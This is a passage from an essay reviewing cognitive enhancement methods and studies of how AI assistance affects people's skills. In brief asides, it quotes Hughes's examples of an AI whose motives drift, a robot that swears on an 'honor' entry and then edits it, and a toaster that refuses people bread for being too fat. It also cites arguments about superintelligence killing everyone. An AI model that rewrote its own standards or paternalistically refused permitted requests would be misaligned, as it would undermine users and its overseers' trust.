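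Letting users choose the settings is a reasonable aim, but evidence from pensions suggests that many people would keep the default, in which case the company that chose it would have decided for them. Letting communities choose instead is not always safe. An assistant configured by a strict religious community might discourage a member from leaving, and the community might sincerely believe that this helps her flourish.

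London and Heidari's framework offers a partial answer. Everyone is entitled to the same kind of minimum, and above it people judge their lives by their own values. They may choose to live below the minimum, provided they could do otherwise. Since practical reason is on Nussbaum's list, an assistant that left Ana permanently unable to plan her own life would be impermissible even if she had enjoyed using it. Someone would still have to decide how much practical reason is enough. London and Heidari let the minimum vary with a person's characteristics, to allow for severe disability, so the standard for Ana would need to reflect what she could do before she used the assistant. Otherwise, the standard would drop as the assistant weakened her abilities.

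## The case for enhancing the human mind

Even a well-designed tutor has to work with the mind its user already has. Some writers would rather improve the mind itself, so that people need less looking after. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) define the term as amplifying core mental capacities such as attention, memory and reasoning, as opposed to a narrow skill. Teaching Ana to read a table of fund fees gives her one such skill, whereas improving her memory would help her with pension funds, contracts and her mother's prescriptions.

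Bostrom and Sandberg's definition also covers computers, which they say have produced the most dramatic gains so far. But a computer helps Ana only while she has it. Changing the mind itself might raise her unaided score (U1 in the yardstick).

### Why people want it

Critics worry that enhancement would be an arms race. If a better memory only helped people beat other applicants to a job, improving everyone's memory would waste money. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that a good memory or a creative mind is worth having even if everyone else has one too, and that cleverer people solve problems for the rest of society. They also think enhancement could make people more autonomous by letting them base their choices on more deeply considered beliefs.

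If that last claim is true, enhancement is a direct alternative to Sunstein's choice engines, which work around people's biases without reducing them. But the claim needs more support, because Ana could become much better at arithmetic and still care too little about her life at 67.

Bostrom and Sandberg suspect that much of the opposition to enhancement is status quo bias, and they cite a "Reversal Test" for detecting it. Under this test, someone who thinks raising people's intelligence would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good. If both changes seem bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about right. There could be a good explanation, such as the risks of any change.

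The sociologist James Hughes gives a more urgent reason for enhancement. In a conference talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), he called for it to give people "a competitive chance against machine minds", both economically and in a conflict. He doubted that designers could rely on a machine staying friendly, because motivations can drift. He illustrated this with a cartoon robot that swears on Wikipedia's entry for "honor" and then edits the entry. He argued that we at least know how enhanced humans think, and that some of them are already friendly. He was also glad that existing software had no will of its own, and gave the example of a toaster that refuses people bread because they're too fat, which nobody would want to argue with.

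In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with machines, and that tiny robots in the brain will connect it to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Sotala and Yampolskiy also list merging with machines among the most promising medium-term responses to AGI. A lot depends on what the added part does. A person who gets facts from it and weighs them herself has a better memory, but if it also reaches the conclusions, the machine is managing her choices, and she might find that harder to notice than if the advice came from a phone.

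Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want an international halt, and they see raising human intelligence as a way to produce people who might eventually solve the problem. Goertzel's Nanny would also give people more time, but by putting a machine in charge. Under a halt, enhanced people wouldn't have to keep pace with AI. But the halt would have to last a long time, because a child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen for intelligence won't be 25 until 2052.

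### Schooling

Schooling is the oldest method of enhancing the mind and has the best evidence. Among other things, it provides what Bostrom and Sandberg call "mental software", such as the rules of multiplication, which save a child from memorising every product. Learning to read changes how the brain processes language, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that conventional methods like this often change the brain more permanently than drugs do.

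In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. They used studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter children to stay in school longer. Ten more years might not add ten times as much, and most people in rich countries already get well over ten years of schooling.

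It's also unclear how general these gains are. Bostrom and Sandberg say that fluid intelligence, the general capacity to solve new problems, is harder to improve than crystallised intelligence, which consists of learned knowledge and methods. They think the rise in average test scores during the twentieth century, about 2.5 IQ points a decade in most Western countries, mostly reflects changes in which forms of intelligence people developed.

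Memory training is an extreme example of a narrow gain. Its users imagine walking through a building and leaving an object in each room to stand for something they want to remember. Nearly all the competitors in one study of the World Memory Championships used this method, and their brains were anatomically ordinary. The method works very well for lists of unrelated items but doesn't seem to help with complex everyday activities.

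### Drugs and brain stimulation

Modafinil is a treatment for narcolepsy that healthy people also take to stay alert. Nobody fully understands how it works. Bostrom and Sandberg report that it improved healthy volunteers' planning and their memory for strings of digits, perhaps partly because it made them think for longer before answering. The gains were larger for people who had initially scored lower. It also improved the performance of sleep-deprived doctors and pilots, although naps worked better than the drug when people had to stay up for 48 hours.

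Later evidence has been less encouraging. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the trials in healthy adults and found an average improvement of 0.12 standard deviations. That would be about 1.8 points on an IQ scale, though most of the trials used narrower tests. This gain is from a single dose, so Ana's U1 would return to its starting level when the drug wore off.

In one experiment that Bostrom and Sandberg describe, rats given a memory-enhancing drug for a long time kept their improvement after the treatment stopped. Rats raised in a more interesting cage improved too, and combining the cage with the drug brought no further improvement. A memory-enhancing drug might also make someone retain more trivia that she'd be happier forgetting.

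Brain stimulation passes a weak current or a magnetic field through the skull to make some groups of neurons more or less likely to fire. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues reviewed studies of single sessions of direct-current stimulation and found no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking. Repeated sessions may do more. In 2022 Robert Reinhart's laboratory reported that 20 minutes of alternating current on each of four days helped healthy people over 65 remember lists of words, and that the benefit lasted at least a month. This is promising for older people's memory, but remembering more words from a list doesn't show that stimulation improves judgement.

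### Brain-computer interfaces

An implanted brain-computer interface records signals from neurons, and software translates them into commands, such as moving a cursor. By 2026, companies including Neuralink had implanted these devices in small numbers of people, most of whom had paralysis. Being able to control a computer is an enormous gain for someone who can't move her hands, but a person who can already use a mouse would undergo brain surgery only to get a second way of moving a cursor.

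No trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. Kurzweil's merger would require devices that put useful information into the brain as well as read commands from it, and that reach far more neurons than current implants do. Any gain would last only as long as the device worked. Bostrom and Sandberg don't consider this dependence a decisive objection, and remark that if it were, agriculture might have been a great mistake.

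### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the method whose gains are easiest to calculate, and companies already sell it. A couple produces several embryos through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each. Software then adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a "polygenic score", and the couple implants the embryo with the highest score.

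The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = E(n) × σ × r

where E(n) is the expected best of n draws from a standard normal distribution, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of genetic scores among siblings in IQ points, and r is the predictor's accuracy, meaning its correlation with those genetic scores. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

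*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points for the genetic differences between siblings. One way to get this number is to assume that half the variance in IQ is genetic and that half of the genetic variance lies between siblings. The variance of IQ is 15² = 225, a quarter of that is 56.25, and its square root is 7.5. With ten embryos and a perfect predictor, the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

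Real predictors are much worse, and the usual tests overstate how well they would work for choosing embryos. Children with high scores tend to have educated parents and comfortable homes, so a score can predict well in the general population partly by identifying advantaged families. That doesn't help in choosing between embryos from the same couple, which would all grow up in the same family. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict?* identifies embryo selection as the use for which prediction within families is relevant.

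*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* provides an independent test using non-identical twins born in England and Wales. Among unrelated adults, a polygenic score one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase of 0.30 standard deviations in general cognitive ability. Between twins in the same family, the figure was 0.15. The equivalent figures for adult height were 0.61 and 0.53, so the association was half as large within families for cognitive ability but only about 13% smaller for height.

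To put this result into the formula:

1. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations is 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 IQ points.
2. Siblings' scores should spread about 0.71 times (1/√2) as widely as the population's, so the score separates siblings by 2.25 × 0.71, or about 1.6 points.
3. Dividing by the full spread of 7.5 gives an accuracy of about 0.21.
4. The gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 7.5 × 0.21, or about 2.4 points.

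The estimate of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.04, so the gain could plausibly range from about 1 to 4 points. A stronger score, the best that the twin study cites, explains 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, a correlation of about 0.33. If half of that correlation also remained within families, the gain would be about 2.7 points. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) reports a similar average gain from simulations, about 2.5 points. The Scientist's *Selecting Embryos for IQ, Height Not Currently Practical* gives that study's result for ten embryos as about three points.

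Companies claim much more. In September 2026, Nucleus Genomics advertised a 14-point difference between the top and bottom embryos in a batch of ten. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) points out that the gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points. This gain implies an accuracy of about 0.62, three times the independent figure.

| Predictor | Accuracy (r) | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 |
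|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Nucleus's claim | 0.62 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Independent twin study | 0.21 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Part of the gap comes from a statistical correction. Nucleus tested its score on siblings who had taken a short reasoning test, then corrected for the test's unreliability to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. This is reasonable, because parents care about ability, not one noisy test result. But the correction can't explain most of the gap. If the twins' tests had a reliability of 0.7, the same correction would raise the independent gain from 2.4 points to about 2.9.

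A better score could explain the rest. Scientists at a company that sells such scores have published results close to Nucleus's, but they kept their method secret, so outsiders can't verify them. When they built a simpler score from public data, its accuracy within families implied gains of roughly 4 to 6 points after the same kind of correction. That suggests the twin study's estimate may be low, although the analysts had a commercial interest.

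Estimates of the maximum gain also vary. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, estimates that selecting among ten embryos with the best possible polygenic score of the current type could add at most 6 IQ points, less than Nucleus claims to have achieved already. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by a writer more sympathetic to the idea, estimates a maximum of 9.

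These gains are all averages over many families, so a couple might pick the top-scoring embryo and get a child less able than its rejected siblings would have been. The US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committees concluded that nobody should yet use polygenic embryo screening clinically. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts the price of a full cycle at $50,000 to $200,000. It puts the number of screened children in 2025 in the hundreds, with the oldest a little over five. No one has compared children selected for intelligence with a control group, so even the 2.4 points are a prediction.

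More embryos would help less than better prediction. Going from 10 embryos to 100 raises E(n) from 1.54 to 2.51, so the independent estimate would rise from 2.4 points to about 4. But a couple with a plentiful supply of eggs could gain more by selecting over several generations of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but discussed amplifying it with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. A laboratory could select an embryo, grow new eggs or sperm from its cells, combine them with others and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. In 2026 the company Conception was still trying to turn blood cells into human eggs.

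### Gene editing and mind uploading

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos whose genes were combined by chance. Tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place so that the cell repairs it with a different sequence. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. Nobody has publicly reported editing an embryo to raise intelligence.

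Intelligence is a difficult target for gene editing because each variant has so little effect. If a typical edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits, and each could go wrong. Editing also requires more knowledge than embryo selection, because many of the variants in a polygenic score probably don't affect intelligence themselves but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does. These variants are still useful for choosing an embryo, but editing them would have no effect on intelligence.

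Mind uploading would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy might then think faster than the original, or make more copies of itself. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't include everything a simulation would need. Even if uploading worked, the person scanned could reasonably ask whether the copy would be them or someone else very like them.

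### Smarter people and more dangerous technology

A small rise in average intelligence could greatly increase the number of exceptionally able people. If everyone gained 5 IQ points, the share of people above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. That would nearly triple the number of potential Nobel laureates, as well as the number of people capable of designing a new virus.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu concluded in 2008 that cognitive enhancement is dangerous without moral enhancement (improving people's motives, such as by strengthening empathy or a sense of fairness). They argued that causing harm is easier than doing good, so a few malicious people could outweigh many helpful ones. Hughes also saw "great promise" in moral augmentation, and thought superintelligent humans would need to be friendly and accountable just as much as superintelligent machines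 would.

Intelligence also helps defenders, who develop vaccines and catch criminals. Whether this is enough to offset the help it gives attackers depends on the technology. It's probably enough for fraud, where the losses are limited and banks can learn from them, but less likely for an engineered plague.

There is no established way to enhance people morally, and people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Hughes describes the familiar case of a runaway train about to hit five children. He says about 90% of people would press a button to divert it towards one person, but about 90% would refuse to push a fat man off a bridge to stop it. Some people with brain damage would push him. They are consistent utilitarians, and Hughes says he wouldn't want to stand next to one on a bridge. A government that made everyone take an empathy drug would be deciding which moral feelings its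 citizens have, and they might afterwards be unable to object. This would be true even if the aim was to protect others, and the policy therefore wasn't paternalistic.

### Would enhanced people keep their values?

Some fear that people would become more capable but stop caring about things that matter. Bostrom and Sandberg quote critics who think enhancement in general could "flatten our souls" and weaken love and attachment. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that shallow uses of enhancement would be the fault of the culture, not the tools, and that these fears concern changes to mood and emotion more than cognition.

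That separation isn't complete, because ordinary education already changes values. Bostrom and Sandberg themselves cite studies suggesting that studying economics makes students more selfish, and warn that education can produce fanatics and cynical manipulators. We also can't settle the matter by asking the enhanced person. If Ana took a drug that improved her concentration and made her indifferent to her friends, she might sincerely report that she had been wasting her time on them.

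Small gains are fairly safe from this objection. Plenty of people already have IQs 5 or 10 points above Ana's, and they love their friends about as much as she does. But nobody has met a person whose brain is mostly software, or whose IQ is 100 points above the present human range, so there is no such reassurance about Kurzweil's merger or an uploaded mind that edits itself. Hughes's argument seems to depend on these larger changes, because an enhancement small enough to leave human values recognisably intact may be too small to let people compete with machine minds.

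Hughes worries that machines' motives could drift, but he also expects that people may become able to edit their own moral intuitions. If they do, each edit weakens his reason for trusting enhanced humans over machines. Going slowly would help, because people could live with one change for some years before making another, and unenhanced friends and relatives could tell them if they had become hard to be around.

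### Parents who choose for their children

Although enhancement is meant to be the alternative to looking after people, it can also be paternalistic, because parents would make many of the decisions for children who can't consent. A parent who gives a healthy eight-year-old a drug to improve her marks is acting paternalistically, as is a parent who sends her to school.

Bostrom and Sandberg point out that embryo selection brings one possible person into existence instead of another and doesn't increase anyone's capacities. On Dworkin's definition, paternalism has to interfere with somebody's liberty or autonomy, and the chosen child had no earlier life for her parents to interfere with. Editing an embryo is closer to paternalism if the child would have existed anyway.

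Some critics call genetic selection a tyranny of the living over the unborn. Defenders answer that a child is no freer if chance picks her genes, and that some enhancements would make her more able to run her own life. The second point is a good defence of selecting for general abilities, but it wouldn't justify selecting for obedience or for a temperament suited to the family firm. Critics also fear that parents will come to treat children as products. Bostrom and Sandberg found no clear evidence for this, and noted that similar predictions about IVF turned out to be wrong.

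Voluntary enhancement can also become hard to refuse. Bostrom and Sandberg mention the suggestion that passengers would prefer airlines whose pilots take drugs to stay alert. A pilot who wanted to keep her job might then have little choice but to take them. Parents could face the same pressure if most of their child's classmates had high scores.

Parents would also depend on a company's idea of a good child. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, Nucleus predicts height, body mass index, hair and eye colour and intelligence, and screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Its slogan is "Have Your Best Baby". A ranking of embryos is much like a choice engine that labels one laptop "Best For You". The parents can refuse the recommendation, but the child has to live with the result without ever seeing the other options.

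## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work

To learn whether an AI system has weakened someone's abilities, researchers have to take it away and test the person again. Several teams have done this with students, programmers and doctors, so there are measured values for U1, the unaided score after using a system. Most of the studies covered minutes, weeks or a few months, so they show how ability begins to change when people get AI help, but not where it would settle after ten years.

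### Learning something new with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with maths. The randomised trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton), and a control group with ordinary class materials. All three groups then took a test without AI.

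KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports results as percentages of the control group's score, which the table sets to 100 in each column.

| Group | Practice problems | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 227 | 100 |

The test covered topics the pupils were still learning, so the plain chatbot group scored lower because they had failed to acquire a skill. They probably still knew more maths than before the sessions, so the harm shows only in comparison with the control group.

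The tutor's users solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but did no better on the test, so the tutor avoided the harm without teaching them anything extra. A school that judged both tools by homework marks would have wrongly concluded that they helped students learn much more.

The trial covered only a few topics at one school. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) has a much larger sample, with millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that pupils could easily hand to a chatbot with problems that were harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Pupils spent less time on the maths problems and learned less from them. Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, so other changes since 2022 could have contributed. But a general decline in effort wouldn't by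 itself explain why the declines were larger on the problems most exposed to AI. FutureEd notes that the paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

Adults who learn on the job have a similar problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could consult GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

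The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to the summary by Anthropic, Tamkin's employer. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how Trio fails.

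Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
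| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts did nearly as well as those without AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. The two who scored 86% might have been people who learn a lot however they study.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but argues that they may learn more overall if they complete more tasks. The AI group scored about three quarters as much as the other group (50/67 ≈ 0.75), so to keep up they would need to complete a third more tasks in the same time, which means spending 25% less time on each. Goedecke points out that half of the AI users spent much of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and that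 the rest were 25% faster. If so, they would roughly break even, assuming each new task teaches as much as the last. But someone who pastes in code for several similar tasks may miss the same lesson each time.

He also finds it odd that a 2025 study used GPT-4o when much better models were available. With a better model, people would have run into fewer mistakes, but those mistakes seem to have been part of how they learned. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, because people using agents don't even have to work out what to ask. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of studies at universities, found no significant difference in learning between students who had ChatGPT-3.5 and those who had the more capable ChatGPT-4.

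### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested skills that people already had, in three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In two of the trials, people solved fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. The third trial used reading comprehension questions.

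| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with an AI assistant could pass this filter without knowing any fractions, so it removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping in the second trial could be due to chance, so the evidence that people give up sooner is weaker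 than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

In the second trial, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems alone, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. Because people chose how to use the assistant, these scores can't establish that hints are harmless. People who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, even though both groups had worked unaided. They were probably keener, or better at fractions than their screening test scores suggested, and the people who wanted answers may have been less keen to begin with. Only the overall gap of 6 points comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

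People do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the difference between the groups must have other causes. One is that the control group had just practised on eleven problems. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They tested people immediately, and the effect might have worn off by the evening. Even then, frequent use could matter, because someone who consults an assistant every hour may rarely perform at her best without it.

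*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a four-week study, provides some evidence for this. People judged whether pieces of information were true, first alone, then with AI, then alone again on new items. Their accuracy after the AI session fell by 7.7 percentage points at each step of the study. Their accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 3.5 points, so they seem to have partly recovered in between. Tiredness could explain some of the drop within a session. The conversations did make people believe less misinformation, but there was no sign of the lasting improvement that Koralus's Socratic adviser would need to produce.

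### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

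Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before (U0) and 22.4% of 648 patients after (U1), a relative fall of about 21%. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors had already learned the skill, since each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The patients had changed slightly between the two periods, but adjusting for their age and sex didn't remove the effect. Workload is harder to rule out, because the analysis includes 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study also had no comparison group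 of doctors who never used the AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination stayed the same, though these were rare enough that a small change would have been hard to detect.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the result as "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to whether she has seen every part of the bowel, or to which growths matter. That is reasonable if the tool is reliable. But if doctors had shifted their attention this way, something else should have improved, and the study's figures show no such improvement. Other correspondents suggest that doctors wait for the AI's markings, and cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less far over the image when they had AI help.

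Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, one of which affects how we should read other medical trials. They cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points compared with unaided doctors. But if the unaided doctors in those trials also used AI with other patients, their skills may have declined. If their detection rate fell as much as the Polish doctors' did, from 28.4% to 22.4%, AI help would raise it to 30.5%. The trial would report a gain of 8.1 points, but the gain over the doctors' original rate would be 2.1 points.

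*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
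|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change is that the inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their unaided performance was about the same at the end as at the start, so they didn't learn from using it. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, and perhaps they had nothing to lose because they never came to rely on it.

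Both results could be correct, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. The Polish result is more relevant to Ana if her pension adviser breaks down for a day, but if she gives it up for good, she may be more like the Norwegian doctors.

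The Norwegian study isn't conclusive either. It had no comparison group, and the inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12% rise. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as reassuring a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline over three years after AI was introduced, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over that long.

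*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or a design open to other explanations. That classification seems right, and the Norwegian results are a further reason for caution. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues cites the Polish figures as early evidence of skill decay, but it came out in February 2026, four months before the Norwegian results.

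### People who got better

AI has also helped people learn. In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues published a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson in a class built around active problem-solving and another at home with an AI tutor. They learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, typically in less time. The result is impressive because the AI tutor was compared with good teaching. But the tests came straight after the lessons, and Harvard students who chose physics may be unusually willing to work through a problem when they could ask for the answer.

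Unlike the Turkish chatbot, Kestin and colleagues' tutor had instructions to take students through a problem one step at a time, and it was given correct solutions. It also replaced the whole lesson, while the Turkish pupils used their chatbots only for practice.

Much simpler help has produced smaller gains. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received maths help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. Hints written by human tutors produced a smaller gain than ChatGPT's, but that difference could be due to chance.

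Professional players of the board game Go have improved since AI programs began beating them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. Quality had changed little for decades, then rose after the superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

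These players compete without a program, so the quality of their moves directly measures their unaided performance. Some of the improvement may come from memorising the openings the program plays most often, and a program will give higher scores to people who have learned to play like it. Even so, the improvement suggests that contact with a superior machine does not always make people worse. People could in principle learn from Goertzel's Nanny and Sunstein's choice engines too, if they studied the systems' decisions as closely as Go players study a program's moves.

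### What separates gain from loss

One likely cause is who makes the first attempt. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, everyone who gave a wrong answer was then shown the correct solution, so the control group also saw answers, but only after trying. People with AI could get them before trying. Go professionals also play their own game first and consult the program later. An adviser could likewise ask Ana which fund she would pick before revealing its own choice, which would take a minute of her time.

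Whether the system gives answers also seems to matter, since the Turkish pupils did worse with the chatbot that gave answers but not with the one that gave hints. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the hinting tutor also had teachers' input. Giving answers isn't always harmful, either. In the experiment with 274 people, ChatGPT gave worked solutions, and the two programmers with the best quiz scores had let the AI write their code and then asked questions about it. A system can encourage such questions, but users still have to do the thinking themselves.

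Many people recommend continued practice as a remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off so that doctors keep up their unaided skills. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper without new data, similarly call on employers to preserve the skills of staff who oversee AI agents. This is sensible, but the Polish centres already had something like it. After the AI was introduced, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, and unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused the fall, doing about half of the examinations unaided wasn't enough to prevent it. Perhaps the days without AI need to be deliberate training, with feedback on what the doctor missed.

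Motivation probably matters as well. A Go professional's income depends on how well she plays alone, but Liu and colleagues paid people the same amount however many fractions they solved, and the programmers received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could. This fits Klick and Mitchell's idea that people put less effort into learning when their mistakes have minor consequences, though none of these experiments varied those consequences. The harm may therefore be smaller than the experiments suggest for people who badly want a skill, and larger for skills that nobody rewards, such as judging whether an insurance renewal is fair.

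### From tasks to whole lives

Most of the tasks in these studies have a right answer, such as the value of a fraction or whether a growth is an adenoma. If Ana has to decide whether to move closer to her mother, researchers have no right answer to compare her decision with.

The closest evidence on what happens when others manage people's lives comes from an experiment with 91 residents of a Connecticut nursing home, published in 1976 by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin. On one floor, residents heard a talk about their responsibility for their own lives. They could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to watch a film. On another floor, residents heard a talk about the staff's responsibility for making them happy. They also got plants, but the nurses watered the plants, and the staff told residents which night they would see the film.

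Three weeks later, 93% of the residents given more responsibility had improved overall, as rated by residents and staff, while 71% of the comparison group had declined. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died (15%), against 13 of the 44 in the comparison group (30%). Rodin and Langer first reported the difference in deaths as clearly significant, then published a correction that called it only marginal. A standard calculation gives a z-score of 1.69, which means a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the residents as independent of one another. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to each group, so any other difference between the floors, such as a kind nurse or a winter infection, could have affected the result.

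The nursing home experiment supports the claim that frail people in an institution may do better with a little more control. It is often cited as proof of a broader claim, that people decline when others run their lives. It measured health, mood and activity, but didn't test whether anyone had become better at making decisions. The residents already had very little control, so the results don't show what happens when a healthy 30-year-old gives up some control. A nursing home also imposes much the same routine on everyone, which a good AI manager would not.

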